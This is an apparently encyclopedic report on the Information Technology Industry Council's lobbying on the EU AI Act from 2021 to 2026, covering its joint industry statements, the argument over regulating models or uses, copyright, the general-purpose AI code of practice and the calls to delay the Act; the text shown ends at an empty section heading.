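# ITI Europe's lobbying positions on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

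## ITI, its Brussels office and the law it sought to change

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies, based in Washington, D.C., with a European office in Brussels. The Brussels office's work has included the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ITI lobbied on the draft while the EU institutions negotiated it. After the Act was adopted, ITI turned to the guidance for companies and the compliance deadlines.

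### The association and its members

ITI was founded in 1916. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a January ranking of technology associations, lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members and Jason Oxman as its chief executive. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023), Strayer, then ITI's head of policy, told a US Senate subcommittee that the membership included internet companies, software and cybersecurity firms, and makers of hardware, chips and network equipment. Some of these members develop AI, and many sell it to other businesses and to governments.

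The most recent list of AI developers among ITI's members comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which on 8 September named Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. It also reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was leaving over a dispute unrelated to Europe. ITI had urged two congressional committees to strip three bills on chip exports from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic supported all three. An ITI spokesperson told Axios that the association had followed "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership". A member can therefore disagree with an ITI position strongly enough to leave. Neither list gives the year in which a company joined, so ITI's papers from 2021 to 2023 should not be read as the views of OpenAI or Anthropic.

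Four separate associations are easy to confuse with ITI: CCIA Europe (the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association), DIGITALEUROPE (which has national trade associations as well as companies among its members), DOT Europe (internet companies) and the Business Software Alliance, or BSA (software makers). ITI, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and BSA each signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), which the German digital association BVDW published, and each gave its own number in the EU's lobbying register. Their memberships overlap, so a large company can put the same request to Brussels through several associations, as well as in its own name. For example, BSA announced in July 2024 that OpenAI had joined it (BSA, 2024), and OpenAI was also in ITI by September 2026.

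### What the Brussels office does

ITI joined the EU Transparency Register in January 2015 and opened its Brussels office in October 2017. Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their budgets and staff in this public register. The *ITI* page on LobbyFacts, a website that two watchdog groups run, reproduces ITI's entry (number 061601915428-87) as it stood in February 2024.

For the financial year from December 2022 to November 2023, which covered nearly all of the final negotiations on the AI Act, ITI declared lobbying costs of between €600,000 and €699,999. This figure does not show how much ITI spent on AI, because it covers every EU file ITI worked on. The subjects ITI lists include privacy, data flows, trade, taxation, cybersecurity and sustainability. ITI also declared between €25,000 and €49,999 for a consultancy, Acumen Public Affairs, in the same year.

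The February 2024 entry lists twelve lobbyists. Four worked on EU matters full time and eight for a quarter of their time, the equivalent of six full-time posts. Five people held passes to the European Parliament in February 2025.

LobbyFacts also lists 61 meetings between ITI and the top of the Commission from 2015 to January 2024, with a warning that some of them appear twice. ITI had talked about AI with Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, as early as October 2018. From 2021 on, six entries give AI as a subject:

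| Date | Whom ITI met | Declared subject | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2021 | Vice-President Věra Jourová | Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act, AI, privacy and data flows | Before the proposal |
| 19 February 2021 | Office of President Ursula von der Leyen | Several technology files, including AI | Before the proposal |
| 19 February 2021 | Office of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager | Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act, AI | Before the proposal |
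| 6 October 2022 | Office of Executive Vice-President Vestager | Data Act, AI Act, EU-US Trade and Technology Council | Two months before the Council settled its position |
| 14 November 2023 | Office of Vice-President Jourová | AI, EU-US cooperation, cybersecurity | Final negotiations |
| 24 January 2024 | Office of Vice-President Jourová | AI | After the political deal, before the formal votes |

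Half of these meetings took place in about the two months before the Commission published its proposal, when it alone controlled the text. The subject lines do not indicate what anyone asked for. The list is also incomplete, since it covers only commissioners, their private offices and the directors-general who head departments. Most of the officials who draft laws rank below that level, and the Commission did not routinely publish their meetings.

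Members of the European Parliament publish their own meetings. MP of the Week's *Giorgio GORI*, a third-party copy of one member's records, lists a meeting between ITI and Gori on 17 February 2026 about the "Digital Omnibus and Cybersecurity Act". The Digital Omnibus was a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, and the entry does not specify which part they discussed. Besides meetings, ITI's register entry mentions events, workshops, public papers, reports and letters, often with other associations.

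### How the EU made the law

The Commission drafts an EU regulation of this kind, which then needs the agreement of both the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the elected Parliament. Each of the two first works out its own amendments. European Sources Online dates the Council's position on the AI Act to 6 December 2022 and the Parliament's to 14 June 2023.

In the trilogue that follows, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council meet behind closed doors, with the Commission as broker. They work through a four-column table showing the Commission's draft, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromises between them. They reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the EU published the law on 12 July.

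Before the Parliament and the Council fix their positions, an association can propose almost any amendment. In a trilogue, negotiators mostly choose between existing wordings, so a lobbying request often means supporting one institution's text over the other's. The public also sees much less of a trilogue, because the institutions do not publish the compromise column as they fill it in.

### What the AI Act requires

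The Act's duties depend mainly on how a system is used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans. The 2024 text listed eight, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

High-risk systems come next, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of a product under those laws can also be high-risk, as with software for robot-assisted surgery. Below this level, the Act requires only openness, and only in certain cases. Chatbot users, for example, must be told that they are dealing with a machine.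 Most other AI systems carry no comparable duties. The length of Annex III mattered a great deal to industry because each entry brings a set of obligations.

Those obligations fall on providers and deployers. The provider is the company that develops a system and places it on the EU market. Before placing a high-risk system on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the legal text, the provider must also sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, register the system, keep logs and correct faults.

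The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank that buys software to assess loan applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties.

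Companies that sell AI to other businesses bear the cost of duties placed on providers, while their customers bear the cost of duties placed on deployers. ITI also addressed this division in Washington, where Strayer told the senators that deployers should be responsible for disclosing to people that an AI system is in use.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the ones behind chatbots, fit badly into a scheme based on uses because they can do many different tasks and because other companies build them into products that the models' developers may never see. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. The 2024 text added one that sets duties at two levels.

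All providers of GPAI models come under Article 53. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect the wishes of rightholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
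- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, and if the model poses no systemic risk.

The upper level covers models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of this as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their possible harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and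 attack.

The Act states much of this in general terms and leaves the detail to other documents, so lobbyists had good reason to keep working on it after the vote. Until the EU has harmonised standards, a GPAI provider can show compliance by following a code of practice, which was published in July 2025. Harmonised standards are technical norms that bring a legal presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither the code nor the standards has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate. Providers of high-risk systems also depend on harmonised standards for that presumption.

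The duties were to apply in stages. These are the dates in the 2024 text:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models; supervisory bodies; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I |

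The table omits two allowances for GPAI providers. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* shows that Article 101, which lets the Commission fine them, did not take effect with the other penalties in August 2025, so their duties applied for a year before any fine was possible. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The first two dates in the table did not change, but in 2026 the EU moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

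### What the evidence can show

ITI's own papers, letters and consultation responses are the strongest evidence of what it asked for, because it chose the wording and signed them alone. But ITI wrote them for the public to read, and they express a consensus among companies with different interests. If a paper omits a subject, ITI may have had no view on it, or its members may have failed to agree on one.

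Joint statements are weaker evidence of any one signatory's position. Fifteen associations signed the September 2023 call that BVDW published, including the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and national groups in France, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. One of its eight requests is to limit Annex III to "truly high-risk use cases", but it names no use that lawmakers should remove. Associations can agree on wording that general without agreeing on much else. ITI accepted the wording, but the statement does not show whether ITI drafted it or which of the eight requests ITI cared about most.

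Press comments are dated, so they show how ITI reacted to a particular proposal or vote. But journalists choose the quotations, and spokespeople rarely discuss individual articles of a law.

ITI's private lobbying requests become public mainly through the EU's rules on access to documents, which let people and organisations in the EU ask the institutions for emails, papers and minutes. These files can be very revealing, but they are incomplete. Officials record only what they think is worth writing down, and the institutions may black out passages and release documents only when someone asks for them. Many of the applications come from watchdog groups, which publish the results with their own conclusions, and the lobbyists' response may be missing. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Information Technology Industry Council did not respond* records one such case, in which the centre invited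 ITI to answer a report on how large technology companies had shaped the EU's plans and got no reply. ITI's silence does not show whether it accepted or disputed the report.

Comparing ITI's requests with the enacted text shows whether ITI got what it wanted, but not whether ITI caused the result. Fourteen other associations made the same eight requests in 2023, and national governments had their own aims. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, attributes the 2026 postponement to late technical standards and the need for more guidance. Crediting ITI with a change would require more specific evidence, such as a private ITI draft whose wording appears in a later official text but in no earlier one.

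## Published positions during the negotiations, 2021 to 2023

### The 2021 consultation and ITI's own papers

The Commission took comments on its proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304 responses, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Web searches found no response from ITI on its own site or on the Commission's "Have your say" portal, though ITI may have filed one. Without the text, there is no sound basis for describing what ITI asked for in 2021 on the definition of AI, the high-risk list, the duties of providers and users, training data, standards or conformity assessment.

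ITI (2023) told a committee of Canada's House of Commons, in a brief dated 28 November 2023, that it had been involved in the AI Act's development since 2020 and was still contributing during the trilogue. Searches found no trilogue paper that ITI signed alone, so the public evidence of its EU requests in these years comes mainly from three joint statements.

The Canadian brief and Strayer's September 2023 testimony to the US Senate are in ITI's name alone. Both concern laws outside the EU and date from two years after the consultation. They show how ITI approached the same subjects in 2023, but not which amendments it sought in Brussels.

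On the definition of AI, ITI warned the Canadians against wording so broad that it would cover nearly all modern software, and against a detailed technical description, which would soon be out of date. It suggested the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had updated that month, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. ITI liked the definition's focus on systems that learn.

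ITI called a system high-risk when a bad outcome could have "a legal or similarly significant impact on people", especially on their health, safety, freedom or human rights. It wanted lawmakers to filter harmless uses out of each category on a high-risk list. It objected in particular to Canada's plan to include systems that moderate or rank online content, which it did not consider comparable to systems used in employment or health care. The European Parliament had added the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to its own high-risk list in June 2023. ITI may well have objected to that entry for the same reason, but the Canadian brief does not mention it.

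Strayer told the senators that lawmakers should divide responsibilities between developers and deployers according to their roles. He also wanted lawmakers to check, before adopting a new requirement, whether international standards could support it. The Canadian brief asked for "voluntary, industry-led" standards. This preference only partly fits the AI Act, because the Act's presumption of conformity comes from European harmonised standards, whether or not these follow international ones.

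In Brussels, ITI signed joint statements in February and September 2023 that supported the Act's aims and sought to limit its scope. Strayer went further, arguing that a new AI law made sense only where existing law did not adequately address a specific harm.

### The three joint statements

ITI and BSA were the only associations to sign all three.

| Date | Signatories | Moment in the talks |
|---|---|---|
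| 23 February 2023 | ACEA (carmakers), AFNUM (French digital companies), BSA, BusinessEurope, CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden machinery), Euralarm (fire and security equipment), EuroCommerce (retail and wholesale), Infobalt (Lithuania), Insurance Europe, ITI, LIKTA (Latvia), MedTech Europe, SEPE (Greece) | The Parliament was drafting its position |
| 29 September 2023 | AFNUM, AmCham EU, Anitec-Assinform (Italy), ASIC (France), BSA, BVDW, CCIA Europe, Cyfrowa Polska (Poland), DOT Europe, eco (German internet companies), European Tech Alliance, Infobalt, ITI, SAPIE (Slovakia), ZPP (Poland) | A few days before a trilogue meeting |
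| 27 November 2023 | BSA, CCIA Europe, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco, ITI | Twelve days before the political deal |

The February signatories wrote to the members of the European Parliament who were negotiating Parliament's amendments to the Act. Insurance Europe's copy of the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) contains seven principles. The signatories asked Parliament to keep the original proposal's risk-based approach and to limit Annex III to uses that are "truly high-risk". They wanted a definition of AI that was in line with the OECD's work and left out "non-AI tools". They also wanted clarity on how the Act would apply outside the EU, no overlap with existing laws and no added uncertainty for investors. They wanted the Act to allocate responsibilities "properly" along the value chain (the companies that develop, adapt, sell and use an AI system) and to leave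 those companies free to allocate responsibilities by contract. In addition to these principles, they asked Parliament to take more time.

The request for contractual freedom was the most concrete of the seven, since it would have let a supplier and its customer decide who did what. The Parliament moved in the other direction with its June text, which would have made unfair terms non-binding if a company imposed them on a small business in a contract for parts of a high-risk system.

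The February statement did not mention general-purpose AI or foundation models, although ChatGPT had been available for almost three months. These models became the main subject after 11 May, when two parliamentary committees agreed to place duties on foundation model providers. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, calls this "perhaps the most significant change" from the Commission's and the Council's drafts.

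The September statement put the issue first among its eight requests. In the text that BVDW published, the signatories wanted lawmakers to focus on such models "if used for high-risk applications". They also wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses, or to limit their liability for what third parties did with a model. CCIA Europe, which led the initiative, said more bluntly in its press release that the rules should not cover "the underlying technology as such".

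The associations also asked in September that the Act not repeat duties from EU laws on data protection, copyright, online platforms, political advertising and platform work. They feared that lawmakers would accidentally ban legitimate practices, citing biometric categorisation, which sorts people by physical or behavioural traits, as an example. They asked for less red tape, a fair balance of responsibilities and support for open-source AI.

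By late November the only remaining signatories were technology associations. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) dealt almost entirely with models. The six associations objected to the "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in the proposals for general-purpose AI. They also opposed a special category for the most capable models and new copyright duties, and they asked for a formal way for companies to share information with each other.

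### Whether to regulate uses or models

The case against regulating models starts from the fact that one model can serve many purposes. The same language model can suggest an advertising slogan or rank job applicants, and only the second use can affect whether someone gets a job. The risk therefore depends on the decision the system influences, and nobody can fully assess it until a company has chosen a purpose, which the developer of a general model often does not do. On this view, legal duties should begin when a company puts the model to a high-risk use, and they should fall mainly on that company. Duties on the model itself would also raise costs for the slogan writer, with little or no gain in safety.

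Speaking for ITI, Strayer told the US Senate that companies and lawmakers must identify risks "in the context of the specific AI use". ITI's Canadian brief also distinguished a model from a system such as ChatGPT, which consists of a model, a user interface and other features. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, described a longer ITI paper on the subject in a statement to the Senate. *Understanding Foundation Models & The AI Value Chain* explained how foundation models relate to generative AI and what part they play in the wider industry.

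The associations were right that the proposals for models departed from the Act's original design. The European Parliament's briefing on the 2021 draft, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the draft's focus as "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise says that the draft made the providers of AI systems the main accountable parties, and that lawmakers added a parallel regime for models after ChatGPT appeared. This does not settle whether the change was a mistake, because the Commission wrote its draft before most lawmakers had to consider products like ChatGPT.

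France, Germany and Italy shared the industry's view. On 18 November, nine days before the six associations published their statement, the three governments circulated a paper on foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes them as saying that the inherent risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the ...". They wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, with no penalties at first. The associations did not go as far, accepting that the Act might contain "obligations designed for AI Foundation Models" and asking for companies and other experts to help shape them.

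On 28 November, a day after the joint statement, ITI told the Canadian committee that the EU had "largely" accepted a risk-based approach in its upcoming Act. The two texts are compatible if ITI approved of the Act's basic scheme and objected only to the additions for models. Each text also suited its audience, since the EU was a useful precedent for ITI to cite in Ottawa while it tried to stop a late change in Brussels.

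The argument for regulating uses is weakest if a model can have faults that matter in almost any use. AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, a brief with more than 50 signatories, argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act should not exempt it. If a model has learned a prejudice from its training data, every product built on it may have the same prejudice. A rule that applies only to uses leaves many companies to check separately for a fault that the developer could have checked for once.

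### An example: screening job applications

The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the press release that accompanied the original proposal, gave CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. ITI would probably have agreed that a tool that ranks applicants by their CVs is high-risk, since its Canadian brief included employment among the areas where a bad outcome could seriously affect people. The filter ITI proposed might still have exempted a tool that only converted CVs to a common layout.

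ITI did not publish a division of duties for this case, so the middle column of the table is reconstructed from the September and November statements and Strayer's testimony. The right-hand column follows the Parliament's text of June 2023.

| Company | ITI's approach | The Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Shares relevant information about the model's abilities and limits; may forbid its use in hiring or limit its own liability | Before release, whatever the later use: reduces foreseeable risks, checks training data for possible bias, tests and documents the model, instructs companies that build on it, and registers it |
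| Tool maker | Carries the provider's duties for a high-risk system, including the conformity assessment | Carries the same provider's duties |
| Employer | Carries the deployer's duties and tells applicants that it uses AI | Carries the deployer's duties, tells applicants, and assesses the effects on fundamental rights before first use |

The tool maker's duties are almost the same in both columns, and the employer's differ by one assessment. The main disagreement is over the developer. The Parliament wanted the developer to do safety work before anyone planned to use the model for hiring, while under ITI's approach the developer would mostly help its customers do their own safety work.

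In the September wording, a rule for models "if used for high-risk applications" could mean either that the developer takes on some legal duties once a customer uses its model for hiring, or that only the tool maker does. On the first reading, the developer could still avoid those duties by forbidding hiring in its terms of use, because the associations had asked for that right too.

The Council's position already gave developers this option, so ITI and the other signatories were in effect supporting the Council's text against the Parliament's on this point. The Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* called the option a loophole and argued that developers should not be able to give up responsibility by ruling out high-risk use in "a boilerplate legal disclaimer".

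A ban on hiring uses would protect applicants from an unsuitable model if the developer watched for violations and cut off customers who broke the rule. Otherwise, the tool maker could ignore the ban and the developer would still collect its fee. The associations did not propose any duty to enforce such terms. But an enforced ban would also have stopped European companies from building lawful hiring tools on those models.

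Supply chains can also include more than three companies. For example, another business might retrain the model on recruitment data before the tool maker buys access to it. CERRE concluded in 2025 that AI value chains were already more complex than the Act's scheme was designed for. This complicates both approaches, because each depends on knowing where one company's responsibility ends and the next one's begins.

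### Can the tool maker find and repair a flaw?

Suppose the language model marks down applicants with career gaps, which puts many women who have taken maternity leave at a disadvantage. The tool maker can discover this by running test CVs through the tool. It usually cannot inspect the model's training data, and it cannot retrain a model that it reaches only over the internet. It can hide employment dates from the model, correct the rankings afterwards or change supplier. These steps may help, but the faulty model stays on the market for other customers. The tool maker must still sign the declaration that its product meets the Act's requirements.

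This problem was one reason to support the Parliament's version. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that the companies that build general-purpose AI should bear most of the responsibility. They said this would give smaller companies insight into the technology they were adding to their products.

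In response, the associations asked in September only for the "sharing of relevant information across the AI value chain". In November the six asked that the Act "formalize a mechanism" through which model providers would pass on necessary information, including about a model's abilities and limitations. In Washington, Strayer had also supported information-sharing between developers and deployers. The November request was a concession, because a formal mechanism would place obligations on developers even if they never sold a hiring tool. The Act's final rules for GPAI models include a duty of this kind.

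If the developer discloses that the model treats career gaps badly, the tool maker can test for this fault or choose another model. But the developer may not have looked for the fault, and nothing in the November statement would have required it to look. Disclosure also doesn't repair the model. The Parliament's text addressed both problems by requiring developers to examine their data for bias and reduce foreseeable risks.

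The associations also left open who would decide which information was "relevant and necessary" and what would happen if a developer refused to provide it. They described an exchange between model providers and "deployers". In the Act's terms, the deployer is the employer and not the tool maker, although the purpose they gave suggests that they meant both. Strayer had also said in Washington that disclosure rules should not force companies to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but the details that explain a model's faults may be among those that a developer most wants to keep secret.

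The developer's position also has some force. A developer cannot test a general model for every job, country and selection method, whereas the tool maker knows the tool's purpose and can test it under realistic conditions. The Parliament kept the tool maker's duty to test, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the developer should also have to do its own safety work.

### Highly capable models and copyright

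By November the negotiators were considering stricter duties for models they called "highly capable" or "high impact". In the text on BSA's website, the signatories objected that the criteria for this category had no clear link to the risk of the systems companies would build with the models. This objection follows from the argument about uses, since a weak model that rejects job applicants can do more harm than a very capable one that only translates recipes.

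The objection is less convincing for dangers that grow with a model's abilities. A more capable model can perform more tasks, including harmful ones its developer never intended, and many companies may build on it. The associations also asked that any technical measurement reflect the scientific consensus and follow consultation with industry, academics and civil society, which suggests they expected that the category might survive. The final Act kept a stricter tier for the most capable models.

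The six associations also opposed new duties concerning copyrighted works used to train AI. Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightholder has not opted out. The associations argued that this system could already help with disputes over AI. They added that copyright did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and that nobody had carried out an impact assessment or a consultation on the new duties.

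Their complaint about procedure was partly justified. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the consultation that closed that August could not have examined copyright duties for them. But these duties were no longer a surprise when the associations published their statement. More than six months earlier, in May 2023, the Parliament's committees had voted to require a public summary of the copyrighted material used to train generative AI.

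The argument that existing law was enough is less convincing on transparency. Article 4 lets rightholders opt out but does not require developers to disclose which works they used, so an author may be unable to tell whether a company respected the opt-out. A public summary provides some of that information without changing who may copy what. Copyright is also relevant to a law on fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property.

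ITI's own papers suggest that it agreed with the other five associations here, rather than just going along with them. Two months earlier, Strayer had said that existing US laws, including copyright law, could deal with AI training data, and had argued for new legislation only where those laws fell short.

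## Published positions after adoption: the code of practice and the call for delay

### How the code came about

The code of practice turns the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models into specific steps. Associations that had opposed duties on models in 2023 could now try to limit what those steps required.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including companies, academics and rightsholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They began in September 2024 and released several drafts for comment. The third draft had a safety section that, according to the Commission, applied only to the few providers whose models might pose systemic risks.

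### Two statements on the third draft

ITI responded to this draft with nine other associations in *Putting Simplification into Action*. The copy on the website of EuroISPA, the European internet providers' association, is undated, but EuroISPA uploaded it in May 2025. The paper refers to "the most recent draft", which was then the third.

They objected to requirements that they called "unnecessarily complex, burdensome, and beyond the scope of the AI Act", and gave four examples:

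- the mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments;
- complex notification and reporting requirements;
- some of the copyright measures;
- an "ambiguous impact on downstream providers", the companies that build on another company's model.

The signatories asked for a final text that was "significantly simpler, less prescriptive and in line with the AI Act". This implies removing anything they considered outside the Act's scope, though they did not list passages to delete. They wanted the Commission to take the same approach to the guidelines accompanying the code and to the template for summarising training content. They also asked it to ensure that "implementation timelines allow companies sufficient time to comply".

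The complaint about third parties has some legal basis. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but does not expressly require outside evaluators to take part. The code's drafters had a good reason to go further, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to judge it safe.

The copyright complaint continued the argument from November 2023. Lawmakers had since put copyright duties in the Act, so by 2025 the associations could only argue that the code went further than the Act. They did not specify which measures did so.

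The signatories also warned that, without changes, the code could "deter participation". The threat was credible because the code is voluntary, although a provider that doesn't sign it still has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

*A Code of Practice that works for Europe* is a separate statement on the same draft, which ITI did not sign. Its signatories include the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications, whose abbreviation, ITL, is easy to confuse with ITI. Only two associations signed both texts.

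| Statement | Signatories |
|---|---|
| *Putting Simplification into Action* | **Allied for Startups**, **Anitec-Assinform** (Italy), BSA, CCIA Europe, Confederation of Danish Industry, DOT Europe, EuroISPA, ITI, Svenskt Näringsliv (Sweden), ZPP (Poland) |
| *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* | **Allied for Startups**, **Anitec-Assinform** (Italy), Bitkom (Germany), Numeum (France), Adigital and Ametic (Spain), NLdigital (Netherlands), ITL (Estonia), Technology Ireland, SAPIE (Slovakia), Startup Hungary, Technology Industries of Finland, AI Chamber, Digital Poland Association, Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic |

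The second list comes from a copy on the Czech confederation's website. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted twelve signatories instead of fifteen, possibly because some joined later.

The second group was slightly more positive about the draft, calling it "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". It also explained the problem for downstream companies better. A company that fine-tunes or modifies someone else's model could not be sure which duties it would take on. The group wanted the Commission to resolve this urgently but, unlike ITI and its co-signatories, did not ask for more time to comply.

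### ITI's comment on the final code

The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late and 23 days before the GPAI duties began to apply. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Andrews quotes Marco Leto Barone, a policy director at ITI. He said that companies would have to decide whether the code was workable, and that ITI would watch how the Commission and the member states judged the code's fit with the Act. He also called for "clear and well-scoped Commission guidelines".

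ITI's response was cautious, neither welcoming nor rejecting the code. BSA and CCIA Europe, which had signed the same statement as ITI that spring, reacted very differently from each other on 10 July. BSA (2025) said that "welcome improvements" had made the code more flexible, but it still had concerns about some provisions. CCIA Europe said that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and that it left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign.

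BSA and CCIA Europe disagreed about the same parts of the text. BSA thought the code now matched the Act's scope better, while CCIA Europe thought key measures still exceeded it. BSA welcomed a reference to the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. CCIA Europe said the copyright section had got worse, citing new rules on handling complaints, specific requirements for search engines and vague plans for new ways to opt out. CCIA Europe accepted that the safety measures were clearer but still objected to those on external evaluations, so the drafters had not fully met the spring statement's demand on third parties.

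The spring statement had therefore hidden real differences. ITI may have taken neither side because its membership was mixed, or because it needed more than a day to study the code.

Some members of the European Parliament thought the experts had conceded too much. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, told IAPP that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He and four colleagues complained to the Commission about late changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened the rules on risk assessment. They also wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted the Parliament on the changes. If that is correct, large developers had better access to the last stage of drafting than the Parliament did, though this does not establish what access ITI had.

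### What ITI asked for on timing in 2025

ITI's known requests on timing from 2025 are brief. The spring statement asked for "sufficient time to comply". In July, Leto Barone said that the Commission's guidelines "must also grant sufficient time for implementation and compliance". He was referring to the rules for AI models, which were about to apply.

Both requests therefore covered the GPAI duties. Neither specified the number of months, set a condition for the extra time such as the completion of standards, or included a call for lawmakers to change the date of 2 August 2025. Neither mentioned the deadlines for high-risk systems or used the phrase "stop the clock".

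Guidelines can explain a regulation but cannot change its dates, so Leto Barone was probably asking for patient enforcement. There are precedents in data protection. Two "Schrems" judgments upset the rules for sending personal data abroad. The lawyer Eduardo Ustaran, quoted by Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, recalled that data protection authorities showed "a degree of tolerance" while companies found new ways to comply.

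ITI had a chance to be more specific on 16 September 2025, when the Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify its rules on data, cybersecurity and AI (European Commission, *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, 2025). Web searches did not find the text of an ITI submission. If ITI filed one, it may have asked for a longer delay, or for a delay to the high-risk rules, which it did not request in its other known statements from 2025.

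### The campaign to stop the clock

Other groups were much more explicit. Complaints about the deadlines had started by January 2025, when eight digital lobby groups told the Commission that the deadlines were "significantly short". Stieffatre's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU* does not name the eight, so it does not show whether ITI was one of them.

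By June, governments were debating a delay too. At a ministerial meeting on 5 June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if standards and guidelines were late. Jan Kavalirek, a Czech deputy minister, proposed a two-year delay. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, said the aim was "synchronizing our clocks" rather than stopping them, and he supported simpler rules but not deregulation.

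On 26 June, CCIA Europe (2025) appealed to the EU's heads of government for "a bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention". Stieffatre, in *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*, reports that the group wanted the pause to last until the missing parts of the framework were in place. MLex's *Tech industry group calls for pausing the EU AI Act's rules* (2025) confirms that the request covered the GPAI rules.

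A week later, the heads of nearly 50 European companies issued an open letter. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of industrial companies and AI developers, according to Silicon Canals. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* quotes their request for "a two-year 'clock-stop'" on certain obligations.

| Who asked | Which obligations | For how long | On what condition |
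|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, in the joint statement and Leto Barone's comment | GPAI duties, without asking for a suspension | "Sufficient time" | None stated |
| CCIA Europe | Those not yet in application, including GPAI duties | No fixed period | Until standards and other missing elements were ready |
| European company heads | Certain obligations, particularly for GPAI models and high-risk systems | Two years | None reported |
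| Jan Kavalirek, for the Czech government | Everything not yet in application, which then included GPAI duties | Two years | None reported |

The Commission refused to delay the Act on 4 July, the day after the company heads published their letter. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports. The GPAI duties took effect on time in August. In the Digital Omnibus on AI of 19 November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

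### The case for delay

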